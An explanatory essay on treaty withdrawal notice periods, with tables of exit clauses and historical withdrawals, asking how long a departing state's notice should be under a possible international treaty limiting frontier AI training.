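# Notice periods for leaving a treaty, and how long an AI treaty's should be

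## What is a withdrawal notice period, and what does it require?

Most treaties contain a clause that lets a member state leave. The state must send a formal notice and then wait for a stated time, called the notice period, during which it remains bound by every obligation in the treaty. The most common notice periods are six and twelve months.

A notice period matters most when a state could do something dangerous soon after leaving and the others would need time to prepare. Both conditions may hold for a treaty limiting the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI). No such treaty exists yet, but researchers have begun to work out what one might contain, including how much notice a departing state should give.

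A state that has joined a treaty is a party to it. "Withdrawal" and "denunciation" both mean a party's lawful exit from a treaty. A treaty with many parties normally continues for the rest after one leaves, but a treaty with only two ends when either leaves.

In *Terminating Treaties*, the legal scholar Helfer (2012) compares an exit clause to an insurance policy, because governments sign more readily and accept deeper commitments when they know they can leave if the agreement turns out badly. The drawback is that partners who fear a departure have less reason to invest in compliance. Withdrawals are infrequent but not extraordinary. Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals from 191 of the 5,416 multilateral agreements that states registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2004.

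### How a state leaves

Withdrawal starts with a domestic decision, and most constitutions have no rules for it. Helfer (2019), in *Treaty Exit and Intrabranch Conflict*, reports that 43 of 190 written constitutions have provisions on leaving treaties, and that 39 of those require the legislature to approve at least some exits. Roughly 140 countries have no written rule, and in most of them the executive has acted alone. International law leaves the decision process to each state. A foreign minister's notice can end a state's membership even if it violates that state's constitution, unless the government corrects the violation or revokes the notice in time. The other parties therefore cannot rely on that state's parliament or courts to slow an exit, though they occasionally do.

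The general rules for giving notice are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty about treaties that has been in force since 27 January 1980 and has 119 parties. Under Article 67, the notice must be in writing. The withdrawing state sends it to the depositary, the government or body that holds the treaty's documents, or directly to the other parties if there is no depositary. A speech or a press release does not start the notice period. Under Article 78, the notice counts as made only when the depositary receives it, and the other parties count as having received it only when the depositary tells them. If a treaty's notice period starts when the depositary receives the notice, the other parties may get slightly less warning than the stated period.

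Most notices are letters of two or three paragraphs that give a date and no reasons. Arms-control treaties are the main exception. They often contain a supreme-interests clause, which lets a state leave if extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests, but requires the state to describe those events in its notice. Helfer observes that these treaties generally let the departing state judge whether the events qualify.

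The notice period then runs, and the other parties' consent is not needed. If the departing state does nothing further, its withdrawal takes effect on the stated date, ending its future obligations under the treaty and its membership of any institution the treaty created. A state that skips a required step, for instance one that stops meeting its obligations without giving notice, is still a party and may be in breach.

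### Lock-in periods and suspension

Some treaties also have a lock-in period, which some scholars call a "waiting period," during which a state may not give notice. It starts when the state joins or when the treaty enters into force. The Paris Agreement on climate change has both a lock-in period and a notice period. It entered into force in November 2016, and no party could give notice in its first three years. President Donald Trump announced on 1 June 2017 that the United States would leave, but the country had to wait out the lock-in period and then a year of notice, so its withdrawal took effect on 4 November 2020. Once a lock-in period ends, the notice period is the only delay left, so a treaty meant to last for decades cannot rely on its lock-in.

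Unlike a state that withdraws, a state that suspends a treaty stops performing it for a while but remains a party. Under Article 57 of the Vienna Convention, states may suspend a treaty if it provides for suspension or if all the parties consent. A serious breach by another party or a fundamental change of circumstances can also be grounds for suspension, under separate rules. During the suspension, Article 72 requires the states concerned to refrain from acts that tend to obstruct the treaty's resumption.

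### The default rules of the Vienna Convention

Article 54 lets a party leave a treaty either as the treaty provides or at any time if all the parties consent, after consultation with the other contracting states. Negotiators can therefore write almost any exit rule they like, and the parties can later waive it if they all agree.

Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers treaties with no clause on termination or withdrawal. A state is presumed to have no right to leave such a treaty unilaterally unless it can show that the parties intended to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. Even then, it must give at least twelve months' notice.

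That wording is a compromise, because the International Law Commission, the United Nations body of legal experts that prepared the convention, could not agree on which treaties carry an unwritten right of exit. Humphrey Waldock, who reported to the commission on the subject in 1963, proposed listing trade treaties and alliances as open to withdrawal, and boundary, peace and disarmament treaties as continuing indefinitely. His lists divided the commission, so the text refers only to the parties' intention and the treaty's "nature". Helfer considers it an open question whether Article 56 also reflects customary law, which binds states that never joined the convention, though at least one commentator insists that it does.

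The presumption against withdrawal applied in 1997, when North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty without an exit clause. The United Nations Human Rights Committee concluded that no party could withdraw, and the Secretary-General said North Korea would need the consent of every other party. North Korea appears to have accepted this, and in 2000 it submitted an overdue report under the covenant.

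It would be unwise for an AI treaty to rely on Article 56 instead of including an exit clause. A treaty limiting a dangerous technology is more like a disarmament treaty than a trade treaty, so without an exit clause its parties might have no lawful way to leave, or might disagree about whether they have one.

Under Article 68, a state may revoke its notice at any time before it takes effect. South Africa gave notice on 19 October 2016 that it would leave the International Criminal Court. A South African court held the notice unconstitutional on 22 February 2017, and the government revoked it on 7 March, more than seven months before the exit date. The Gambia also revoked its notice to leave the court (Helfer 2019, *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*). A treaty can have its own rule on revocation, and lawyers argued over whether the United Kingdom could revoke its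 notice to leave the European Union without the other members' agreement. One drawback of easy revocation is that a government can give notice as a bargaining move, collect concessions while the period runs, and then stay.

Under Article 70, a departing state no longer has to perform the treaty once its withdrawal takes effect. Rights, obligations and legal situations that arose from performing the treaty before then survive. Article 43 also preserves any duties the state has under international law independently of the treaty. According to *Exiting Custom* (Helfer 2010), the state also remains responsible for earlier violations. After Trinidad and Tobago denounced the American Convention on Human Rights in 1999, the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights applied this principle and kept its jurisdiction over acts from before the denunciation took effect.

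This protection has fairly obvious limits for AI. A state that secretly trained a forbidden system during its notice period would still be responsible for the breach after it left the treaty, but it would also still have the system.

### What the wait is for

States have three uses for a notice period, and the most important is to warn the other parties. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966) explain the choice of twelve months for treaties without an exit clause. The commission had found six-month periods mostly in renewable treaties, where a party gives notice at or before the renewal date, and twelve-month periods more often in treaties of indefinite length. It preferred the longer period to give "adequate protection to the interests of the other parties". That is a sensible reason to choose a longer period, but the commission took the number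 from existing practice and did not estimate how long the other parties would need to respond to a withdrawal.

A notice period also gives the other parties warning and time to watch the departing state. That state remains bound by the treaty until the period ends, so it cannot lawfully announce its withdrawal and break the treaty's rules the next day. Helfer argues that this discourages sudden, opportunistic withdrawals.

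The notice period also leaves time for the withdrawal to be reversed or the treaty renegotiated. The government may change its mind, lose power or get the amendment it wanted, and domestic opponents can go to court. In December 1978, President Jimmy Carter gave a year's notice that the United States would end its mutual defense treaty with Taiwan. Opponents sued, and the notice period was long enough for the case to reach the Supreme Court, which dismissed it on 13 December 1979, before the termination took effect.

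Finally, the parties need time to wind up whatever they have built together. Under the Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protect the victims of war, for example, a denunciation normally takes effect after a year, but a departing state that is at war must wait until there is peace and the people the conventions protect have been released and repatriated. Other treaties keep some obligations in force after a state leaves. A state that leaves the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea must still meet the financial and contractual obligations it incurred as a party. The parties to an AI treaty with inspections would have to deal with things such as monitoring equipment inside data centers and confidential files about each party's facilities.

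These purposes may require different lengths of notice. A few months might be enough to remove equipment, but a renegotiation may have to wait for an election.

### What an AI treaty would restrict, and until when

The treaties discussed here would restrict frontier development, which means training or improving AI systems that are at least as capable as the best existing at the time. Developers train a system by having computers repeatedly adjust its billions of internal numbers until it performs well on an enormous body of examples. Compute is the amount of calculation this takes. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would perform about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days at full speed. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit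 Frontier AI*, assumes a treaty between the NATO members and China that caps the compute used to train an AI. Finke points out that such a cap would slow progress without stopping it, because better data and algorithms would still let developers get more from the same compute.

A cap on large training runs would also miss two things that negotiators might want a treaty to cover. The first is post-training, the further training of an existing model. It includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens behavior that scores well. A state that already has a capable model could improve it this way without training a new one from scratch. The second is hardware. Compute is the number of chips multiplied by their speed and by the time they run, so a treaty could also limit how many advanced AI chips anyone may concentrate in one place. Inspectors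 can count chips and the buildings that house them because they are physical objects.

Every party's obligations continue "unabated" during the notice period, in Helfer's word, so the departing state must observe the caps and admit the inspectors until the last day. The parties that stay could not lawfully start a forbidden training run as a precaution while the treaty still binds them.

However, a state can still lawfully prepare to leave during the notice period in any way the treaty does not prohibit. If the treaty caps only training compute, a departing state could use the period to buy chips, build data centers, collect data and test its methods on runs below the cap, then begin the forbidden run on the day its withdrawal takes effect. Finke sees the same weakness in a treaty with a fixed end date. Developers who were confident that the parties would not renew it could use the remaining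 time to prepare. The parties might have to amend the limits to cover such preparation, which would make the treaty harder to enforce.

Good faith seems a weak basis for objecting when a departing state builds a data center that the treaty allows. Article 26 of the Vienna Convention does require parties to perform a treaty in good faith, and Helfer counts good faith among the limits on denunciation. But the convention's rule against undermining a treaty during suspension, in Article 72, has no equivalent for a state that has given notice. The protection that a notice period gives therefore depends on what the treaty prohibits as well as on the number of months. Under a cap on training alone, a departing state could lawfully spend a twelve-month notice period building data centers, whereas a limit on chip concentrations would stop it from assembling an oversized cluster until the period was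 over.

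## How long are notice periods in existing treaties, and why do they differ?

Notice periods in the best-known treaties range from three months to two years. Most arms-control treaties require three or six months, and treaties on other subjects usually require at least a year. This is surprising, because a state that leaves an arms-control treaty can endanger the remaining members within months, while a state that leaves a climate agreement causes harm slowly.

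The table lists the exit rules of sixteen treaties. "Statement of events" marks a supreme-interests clause that requires the departing state to describe the events that led it to leave. The Washington Naval Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and New START are no longer in force.

| Treaty and subject | Article | Notice period | Lock-in period | Reasons required | Recipient of the notice |
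|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963): nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | IV | 3 months | None | Supreme interests must be at stake, but no statement | All other parties |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, NPT (1968): spread of nuclear weapons | X | 3 months | None | Statement of events | All other parties, UN Security Council |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | XIII | 3 months | None | Statement of events | All other parties, UN Security Council |
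| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | XVI | 90 days | None | Statement of events | All other parties, the convention's Executive Council, depositary, UN Security Council |
| New START (2010): US and Russian long-range nuclear forces | XIV | 3 months | None | Statement of events | The other party |
| ABM Treaty (1972): US and Soviet missile defenses | XV | 6 months | None | Statement of events | The other party |
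| INF Treaty (1987): US and Soviet ground-launched missiles | XV | 6 months | None | Statement of events | The other party |
| Open Skies Treaty (1992): unarmed observation flights | XV | 6 months | None | None | Either depositary, all other parties |
| Ottawa Convention (1997): anti-personnel mines | 20 | 6 months, longer during armed conflict | None | Full explanation | All other parties, depositary, UN Security Council |
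| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | 17 | 12 months, longer during armed conflict | None | Statement of events | Depositary |
| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | XVI | 1 year | 1 year from the treaty's entry into force | None | Depositary governments |
| North Atlantic Treaty (1949): the NATO alliance | 13 | 1 year | 20 years from the treaty's entry into force | None | US government |
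| Rome Statute (1998): the International Criminal Court | 127 | 1 year | None | None | UN Secretary-General |
| Paris Agreement (2015): climate change | 28 | 1 year | 3 years from the party's own entry | None | UN Secretary-General |
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922): warships | XXIII | 2 years | No exit before 31 December 1936 | None | US government |
| Treaty on European Union | 50 | 2 years by default | None | None | European Council |

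The NPT's notice period is three months under Article X of the treaty, though Finke gives it as six. Three months differs slightly from ninety days, since three calendar months can last from 89 to 92 days. Helfer notes that lawyers calculate the exit date differently depending on which unit a treaty uses.

Some of these periods can lengthen after a state gives notice. If a state is at war when its six months under the Ottawa Convention run out, it stays bound until the war ends. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has a similar rule. A state probably wants the forbidden weapons most when it is at war, so the rule keeps it in the treaty when it has the strongest reason to leave. The NPT has no such rule, and a state could cite a war as the extraordinary event that justifies withdrawal and leave three months later.

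Two of the treaties also require the parties to meet after one of them gives notice of withdrawal. Canada and Hungary, the depositaries of the Open Skies Treaty, must convene a conference between 30 and 60 days after they receive a notice. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, all five naval powers had to confer within a year of a notice, because any one power's notice would end the treaty for everyone. The two-year notice period gave them time to negotiate a replacement or design new ships.

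### How Article 50 and the Paris Agreement work

The European Union and the Paris Agreement do not have fixed notice periods of two and four years respectively, though commentators often give those figures.

Under Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union, a state that wants to leave notifies the European Council, which brings together the members' heads of state or government. The Union and the departing state then negotiate a withdrawal agreement, and membership ends on the day it enters into force. If no agreement is in force two years after the notification, membership ends then. The European Council can extend the two years, but only unanimously and with the departing state's consent.

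The two years are therefore a default, and membership could end after six months if both sides were ready. British membership ended after about 34 months because the parties agreed to several extensions. The departing state cannot shorten the period on its own, and the other members cannot extend it if that state refuses. This arrangement suits a union whose members share laws and a budget and need time to separate them. It would be weaker protection against a dangerous departure, because the members most worried about it could not extend the period without the departing state's consent.

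Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, in *Insuring the weak*, explain why the European Union has an exit clause. They argue that states demand one when they expect others to outvote them, and give the example of the eastern European countries that were about to join a union in which members had lost most of their vetoes. Consistent with this argument, they find that among international organizations created between 1945 and 2014, exit clauses are more common where members decide by majority or weighted vote than where they decide unanimously. However, the argument does not explain why the EU's clause sets a two-year wait.

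The four years in the Paris Agreement consist of a three-year lock-in and a one-year notice period. Under Article 28, the lock-in starts when the agreement enters into force for each party. States that were parties from the start in November 2016 could give notice from November 2019, while a state that joined in 2026 would have to wait until 2029. After the lock-in, a party can leave one year after giving notice. The United States had to wait out the lock-in the first time it withdrew. It rejoined in February 2021, so its new lock-in had already expired when it gave notice again in January 2025.

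The starting date of a lock-in makes a large difference to states that join late. NATO's twenty-year lock-in ran from the treaty's entry into force in 1949. Finland joined in 2023, so it has never had a lock-in and could leave on a year's notice like any founding member.

A state could also avoid the Paris lock-in by leaving the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change. Article 28(3) of the Paris Agreement, which Helfer quotes, treats any state that leaves the convention as having left the agreement too. The convention has the same exit terms, but it entered into force in 1994, so its lock-in had expired for most parties long before the Paris Agreement existed. In 2017 the United States could have left both treaties on one year's notice. If negotiators put a treaty's main limits in a later agreement attached to a general convention, they need to check that the convention's exit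 clause is at least as strict.

### Where three months and six months came from

The three-month notice period in arms control goes back at least to the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom negotiated in Moscow in July 1963. On 17 July the negotiators sent most of the text to a drafting committee but kept back two controversial articles, on withdrawal and on peaceful nuclear explosions, according to the Department of State's *Telegram 184 from Moscow, July 17*. The chief American negotiator, Averell Harriman, hoped to give up the article on peaceful explosions in return for an adequate right to withdraw. Washington had agreed to that trade the day before, according to the notes to the Department of State's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*.

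The Soviet delegation submitted its own withdrawal clause on 18 July, which would have let a party leave because of "extraordinary circumstances". Harriman objected the next day that this "might be almost anything". According to the Department of State's *Telegram 223 from Moscow, July 19*, he asked the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, for two changes. A party would be able to leave only if "any nuclear explosion has occurred in prohibited environments", and there would be a time limit on the grounds it could use. Harriman's wording covered a test by a country outside the treaty.

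The Department of State told Harriman to hold firm. It thought the Soviet clause would create a "totally illusory arrangement" that a party could cancel on 90 days' notice for any reason, and that the Senate would reject it. The department also wanted him to explain a Western legal distinction between a state's power to abrogate a treaty and its right to withdraw. Any state can stop complying with a treaty, but it has a right to leave only if the treaty gives it one.

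By 22 July Harriman thought the matter could be handled without changing the Russian wording, according to the Department of State's *Telegram 271 from Moscow, July 22*. The three governments signed the treaty on 5 August. Under the text reproduced by the American Presidency Project (1963), a party may leave on three months' notice if it believes that extraordinary events "related to the subject matter of this Treaty" have put its supreme interests at risk. The United States had secured the requirement that the events relate to the treaty's subject, but each party could still judge for itself whether they qualified.

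Both of Harriman's proposed changes concerned the grounds for leaving. He did not ask for a longer notice period in that exchange, although Washington's complaint had mentioned the 90 days. Neither side seems to have thought the three months in the final treaty worth disputing.

Later negotiators reused the clause. The NPT repeats its main sentence almost word for word and adds that the departing state must also notify the UN Security Council and describe the extraordinary events in its notice. The Biological Weapons Convention has the same terms, and the Chemical Weapons Convention's are nearly the same, with 90 days instead of three months. The Security Council requirement gives the notice period a purpose it lacked in 1963, because the council can meet and act before the withdrawal takes effect.

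The origin of the six-month period is harder to trace. The United States and the Soviet Union used it in the 1972 ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and START, the 1991 treaty that reduced their long-range nuclear forces. The Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty of 2002 returned to three months and dropped the requirement to give reasons. New START, signed in 2010, kept the three-month period but restored that requirement. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which would extend the 1963 ban to underground tests but has not entered into force, requires six months.

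These notice periods do not match how quickly a departing state could act. The ABM Treaty's is longer than the test ban's, but a country with a bomb ready could test it in the atmosphere on the day it left the test ban, while a nationwide missile defense would take years to build. Negotiators who wanted to protect the remaining parties from sudden moves would have had more reason to give the test ban the longer period.

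The United States had recently seen how long a response could take. The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on 1 September 1961, ending an informal moratorium. The United States resumed underground tests two weeks later but did not test in the atmosphere again until 25 April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet tests began. Three months' notice would have covered less than half of that delay.

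### What the statistical studies found

Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, argued that exit clauses vary too much to be standard text that negotiators copy from one treaty to the next, which is how many lawyers had regarded them. He also argued that governments may care as much about the terms of exit as about a treaty's main obligations. Political scientists have since tested whether the variation follows a pattern.

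In *Exit, No Exit*, Koremenos and Nau (2010) studied a random sample of 142 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, the UN's published collection of the treaties states register with it. According to Helfer's summary, 60 percent had an exit clause, including almost all of the human rights agreements but fewer than half of the security agreements. Most of the sampled agreements were between two states, so the sample represents ordinary treaties better than large multilateral ones. An earlier survey of treaties registered between 1967 and 1971 found exit clauses in nearly 90 percent.

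Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, studied a larger random sample of 234 agreements and found withdrawal provisions in 70 percent. She found escape clauses, which let a state temporarily depart from some obligations while remaining a party, in 19 percent, and an agreement can have both. Only 13 agreements had no withdrawal provision, escape clause or end date. States therefore nearly always keep some way of getting free of a treaty they sign, and treaties differ mainly in how long that takes.

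Koremenos attributes those differences to the problem each treaty has to solve. In *(Re)discovering the continent* (2016), another chapter of the same book, she describes an enforcement problem as one in which each state would gain by breaking the agreement while the others kept to it. Some environmental agreements have this problem, because a country can enjoy cleaner air without reducing its own pollution. Agreements on technical standards usually do not, because although states may disagree over which standard to choose, none gains by departing from it once it is chosen.

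A longer notice period reduces the gain from leaving suddenly. Suppose several countries have agreed to limit fishing, and one country's rivals would need eight months to get their fleets back to sea. If that country can leave after three months' notice, it has the fishing grounds to itself for five months. If it must give at least eight months' notice, its rivals' fleets are ready by the time its obligations end, and it gains nothing by moving first. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) applies the same reasoning to environmental treaties, which have struggled to attract and keep members, and suggests that long notice periods should encourage states to join.

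A commitment problem, by contrast, arises when a government has good reason to make a promise now but will have reason to break it later, after others have relied on it. For instance, a government may promise to treat foreign investors fairly, but once a foreign company has built a factory, the government might gain by seizing it. A notice period gives limited protection here, since the government could give notice the day after the factory opens. A lock-in period keeps the government bound during the years when the others are most exposed.

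Koremenos's results, as Helfer reports them, agree with this reasoning: treaties that address enforcement problems are more likely to have long notice periods, and those that address commitment problems are more likely to have long lock-in periods. The NATO treaty fits the lock-in result well. Its members planned their defenses around promises of help that an ally might regret in a crisis, and they ruled out any exit for twenty years.

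In *Never Let Me Go*, Huikuri and Shim (2024) studied one kind of treaty in much more detail, coding the exit rules of 2,536 bilateral investment treaties, in which two states promise to protect each other's investors. Some can be terminated at any time, and others only after an initial term of five years to several decades. The strictest can be terminated only during a set window, and they renew automatically if a state misses it.

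To compare such different clauses, Huikuri and Shim calculated an "effective commitment period" for each treaty, which is the number of years the treaty would stay in force if one state moved to terminate it the day after ratification. This combines the lock-in and notice periods into one number. By the same measure, the Paris Agreement commits a new party for four years.

They argue that the main bargaining power lies with the country whose companies invest abroad. In their view, its government wants to bind the country receiving the investment for as long as possible, but the same terms will bind its own successors, who may want to change their policies on health or the environment. The results suggest that democracies decide how long to commit according to how much they trust the partner. When the investing country was a democracy, the effective commitment period was longer the less democratic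 the receiving country was, even after controlling for other features of the treaty and of the two countries. They found no such effect when the investing country was an autocracy. Interviews with treaty negotiators supported their interpretation.

An AI treaty between the United States and China would raise a similar dilemma, because each government would want to be able to leave quickly while the other could leave only slowly. The investment treaties suggest that a democracy will sometimes accept a long commitment to bind an autocratic partner. But the comparison is loose, because in most investment treaties one side could largely set the terms, and neither side risked its security by staying in.

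### Do short arms-control periods fit the pattern?

The NPT and both weapons conventions require only about three months' notice, which is short even by ordinary standards. By Finke's count, four months is at the 28th percentile of the 86 notice periods that Koremenos and Nau analyzed. On Koremenos's findings, arms-control treaties should tend to have long notice periods, because arms control appears to be a clear case of an enforcement problem. A state that secretly keeps a forbidden weapon gains most when its rivals have given theirs up.

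A statistical tendency can hold despite a few exceptions, especially when it was found mostly in bilateral agreements on less dangerous subjects. Arms-control negotiators may also have relied on other provisions against cheating. Koremenos found that 63 percent of disarmament agreements formally involve an international organization in monitoring, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements. If inspectors are likely to catch a violation early, the parties have less need for a long notice period to deter it.

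Monitoring is only a partial substitute, however. It helps against a state that cheats while it is a party, but a state that leaves lawfully can send the inspectors home unless another agreement keeps them there. Similarly, a duty to explain an exit may embarrass a government and gives the Security Council something to discuss, but the departing state decides for itself whether its reasons are good enough.

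The other explanation is that governments put their own freedom of action first. The supreme-interests clause begins by affirming that each party acts "in exercising its national sovereignty", and a state that believes its survival is at stake will not want to wait a year. The nuclear treaties offer some evidence for this. The United States and the Soviet Union led the negotiation of the NPT, which has a three-month notice period. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is on a closely related subject but requires twelve months' notice. Finke notes that no state with nuclear weapons has signed it, so only governments without arsenals have accepted the longer wait.

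The Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, complicates this account because the same two superpowers accepted a year's notice in it, only four years after the test ban. Perhaps the long notice period mattered little to them because neither expected to want such weapons soon. But they also accepted six months in the ABM Treaty, which limited defenses that both had begun to build, so they did not always insist on the shortest possible period.

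The three-month treaties seem better explained by states wanting to keep their freedom of action. The 1963 telegrams show governments bargaining over which reasons for leaving would be allowed, and the later treaties repeat a notice period that neither side had tried to match to the time needed for a response. There is too little evidence on the six-month treaties for a firm view. For an AI treaty, the three-month precedent shows what powerful states have been willing to sign, but it is only weak evidence of how much warning other states would need.

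## What have states done while the notice period was running?

The table lists nineteen notices of withdrawal whose notice periods have ended. In thirteen cases the state left on the original date, in one it left later, and in five it decided to stay.

| State and treaty | Notice given | Exit due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, Washington Naval Treaty | 29 December 1934 | 31 December 1936 | Left |
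| United States, ABM Treaty | 13 December 2001 | 13 June 2002 | Left |
| United States, INF Treaty | 2 February 2019 | 2 August 2019 | Left |
| Burundi, Rome Statute | 27 October 2016 | 27 October 2017 | Left |
| Philippines, Rome Statute | 17 March 2018 | 17 March 2019 | Left |
| United States, Paris Agreement (first exit) | 4 November 2019 | 4 November 2020 | Left, rejoined in February 2021 |
| United States, World Health Organization (second notice) | 22 January 2025 | 22 January 2026 | Left |
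| United States, Paris Agreement (second exit) | 27 January 2025 | 27 January 2026 | Left |
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, Ottawa Convention | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | All three left |
| Finland, Ottawa Convention | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | Left |
| Poland, Ottawa Convention | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Left |
| United Kingdom, Treaty on European Union | 29 March 2017 | 29 March 2019 | Left on 31 January 2020 |
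| South Africa, Rome Statute | 19 October 2016 | 19 October 2017 | Revoked notice on 7 March 2017 |
| Gambia, Rome Statute | 10 November 2016 | 10 November 2017 | Revoked notice on 10 February 2017 |
| United States, Universal Postal Union | 17 October 2018 | 17 October 2019 | Stayed after a reform in September 2019 |
| United States, World Health Organization (first notice) | 6 July 2020 | 6 July 2021 | Revoked notice on 20 January 2021 |
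| Hungary, Rome Statute | 2 June 2025 | 2 June 2026 | Revoked notice on 29 May 2026 |

### Preparing for what the treaty forbade

The United States began building missile silos two days after it left the ABM Treaty, which barred it and Russia from deploying a nationwide missile defense. It had given Russia six months' notice on the day Bush announced the withdrawal. In *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, Bush (2001) said the treaty hindered the government's ability to protect Americans from terrorist or rogue-state missiles.

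According to the Arms Control Association's *Missile Defense Test Site Contracts Awarded*, preliminary work at the silo site in Fort Greely, Alaska, started in August 2001, four months before the United States gave notice that it would leave the ABM Treaty. On 16 April 2002, with two months of the notice period left, Boeing gave the construction company Bechtel a contract worth about $60 million to build the silos, starting in mid-June. The Army Corps of Engineers hired another company the same day to put up the site's buildings. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June, and officials broke ground for the silos two days later (Boese 2002, *U.S. Withdraws From ABM Treaty; Global Response Muted*).

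The notice period did delay some of the work. A missile defense spokesman told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that construction of the facility had to wait for the formal withdrawal. Boese notes that the treaty would have allowed the site if it were only for testing, but the Pentagon also wanted interceptors it could fire in an emergency. The delay was probably short, because the weather at Fort Greely allows only about seven months of outdoor work a year and much of the notice period fell in winter. The National Guard, whose soldiers operate the site, says the system became operational in September 2004, 27 months after the withdrawal.

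Russia had little need for the warning. In *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw*, Putin (2001) called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security, because Russia could already penetrate missile defenses. He and Bush signed a new treaty on long-range nuclear forces in May 2002, during the notice period. The day after the United States left, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, an earlier arms reduction treaty. Boese considers this largely symbolic, since START II had never entered into force. American opponents of the withdrawal made little use of the six months. Thirty-one members of the House of Representatives sued to stop it only two days before it took effect, and a court dismissed their case that December.

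The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The United States had accused Russia for years of violating it with a new cruise missile. When the United States gave notice on 2 February 2019, it also suspended its obligations under the treaty, and Russia suspended its own too. The Pentagon had limited itself to research that the treaty allowed, but the suspension freed it to start making parts for banned missiles. On 18 August, 16 days after the withdrawal took effect, the Pentagon fired a version of the Navy's Tomahawk cruise missile from land, and it flew more than 500 kilometers.

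That test came quickly because the missile and the launcher already existed. The Army did not send its new ground-based Tomahawk launcher abroad until April 2024, for an exercise in the Philippines. The six months of notice were too short to produce a settlement, and the suspension meant that the treaty's limits were not in force during that time. Russia said it would not deploy such missiles in any region unless the United States did so first, but abandoned that promise in August 2025.

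Japan had a two-year notice period under the Washington Naval Treaty and used it to design the largest battleships ever built. Its naval staff asked for designs in October 1934, two months before the government gave notice. Over the next two years naval architects drew about two dozen versions, while the treaty still limited battleships to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. The resulting Yamato class displaced more than 60,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns. None of this design work violated the treaty, which regulated only the ships themselves. Builders laid the first keel in November 1937, ten months after the treaty expired.

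The other naval powers prepared as well. They met Japan in London in December 1935, as the treaty required, and Japan walked out in January. Britain, the United States and France then agreed on new limits, which they could relax if Japan stayed outside. Britain began building two battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the old treaty expired and well before Japan started on the Yamato. The two years' notice had given Britain enough time to design and order new ships. But Japan kept the Yamato's size secret, so its rivals had to plan without that information.

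In all three cases the departing state used the notice period to prepare, which shortened the time between its exit and its first forbidden act. That time was two days for the silos, 16 days for the missile test and ten months for the battleship. The treaties did little to prevent this preparation, so six months' notice set a government back by less than six months. The remaining parties gained from the warning only if they could prepare too, as Britain did.

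### Decisions to stay

In three of the five reversals, a new government revoked its predecessor's notice. Gambia's President Yahya Jammeh gave notice in November 2016 that the country would leave the International Criminal Court, and lost an election three weeks later. The winner, Adama Barrow, had promised during the campaign to keep the country in, according to the European External Action Service (2017), the European Union's diplomatic service. His government delivered the revocation on 10 February 2017 (United Nations, *Statement attributable to the Spokesman for the Secretary-General*), exactly three months after the notice.

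Hungary came much closer to leaving. Prime Minister Viktor Orbán announced the withdrawal on 3 April 2025, during a visit by Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. The court wanted Netanyahu arrested on charges of war crimes and crimes against humanity, but Hungary did not arrest him. It gave formal notice on 2 June, according to the United Nations' *Hungary* (2025). In July the court's judges referred Hungary to the Assembly of States Parties, where the member states meet, for failing to arrest Netanyahu, as ABC Color's *La CPI celebra que Hungría frene su salida del tribunal* (2026) reports. Hungary's notice therefore did not stop the court from holding it to its obligations as a member.

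Orbán lost the April 2026 election, and his successor, Péter Magyar, had said that Hungary would stay. Bulin's *Hungaryʼs parliament revokes countryʼs withdrawal from International Criminal Court* reports that on 26 May Magyar sent parliament a bill to cancel the withdrawal. The bill passed the next day by 133 votes to 37, according to Parliamentarians for Global Action's *Hungarian Parliamentarians Vote to Support the International Criminal Court* (2026). The United Nations' *Hungary* (2026) dates the revocation to 29 May, four days before Hungary would have left.

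The other members of the court had no power to stop Hungary, and they mostly issued statements. The president of the Assembly of States Parties expressed regret in 2025, and the assembly's leadership welcomed the reversal a year later (Erkul Dayanc, 2026, *ICC assembly welcomes Hungary's decision to remain party to Rome Statute*). These statements probably didn't change the result, because Orbán's government ignored them and Magyar had already promised to stay.

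The third reversal by a new government came in the United States. President Donald Trump's administration gave notice in July 2020 that the country would leave the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency. Joe Biden won the presidential election that November and revoked the notice on his first day in office, more than five months before it would have taken effect.

In South Africa the government that gave notice stayed in power, but a court ordered it to revoke the notice. The largest opposition party, the Democratic Alliance, had argued that the executive needed parliament's approval to leave the Rome Statute. The government replied that the constitution required approval only for joining treaties. According to the Library of Congress' *South Africa* (2017), the High Court in Pretoria sided with the opposition because parliament had the power to bind the country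 to the treaty, and so also had to decide whether to leave it. The government then revoked the notice. It gave the judgment as its only reason in its letter to the Secretary-General, published as the United Nations' *Withdrawal of Notification of Withdrawal* (2017).

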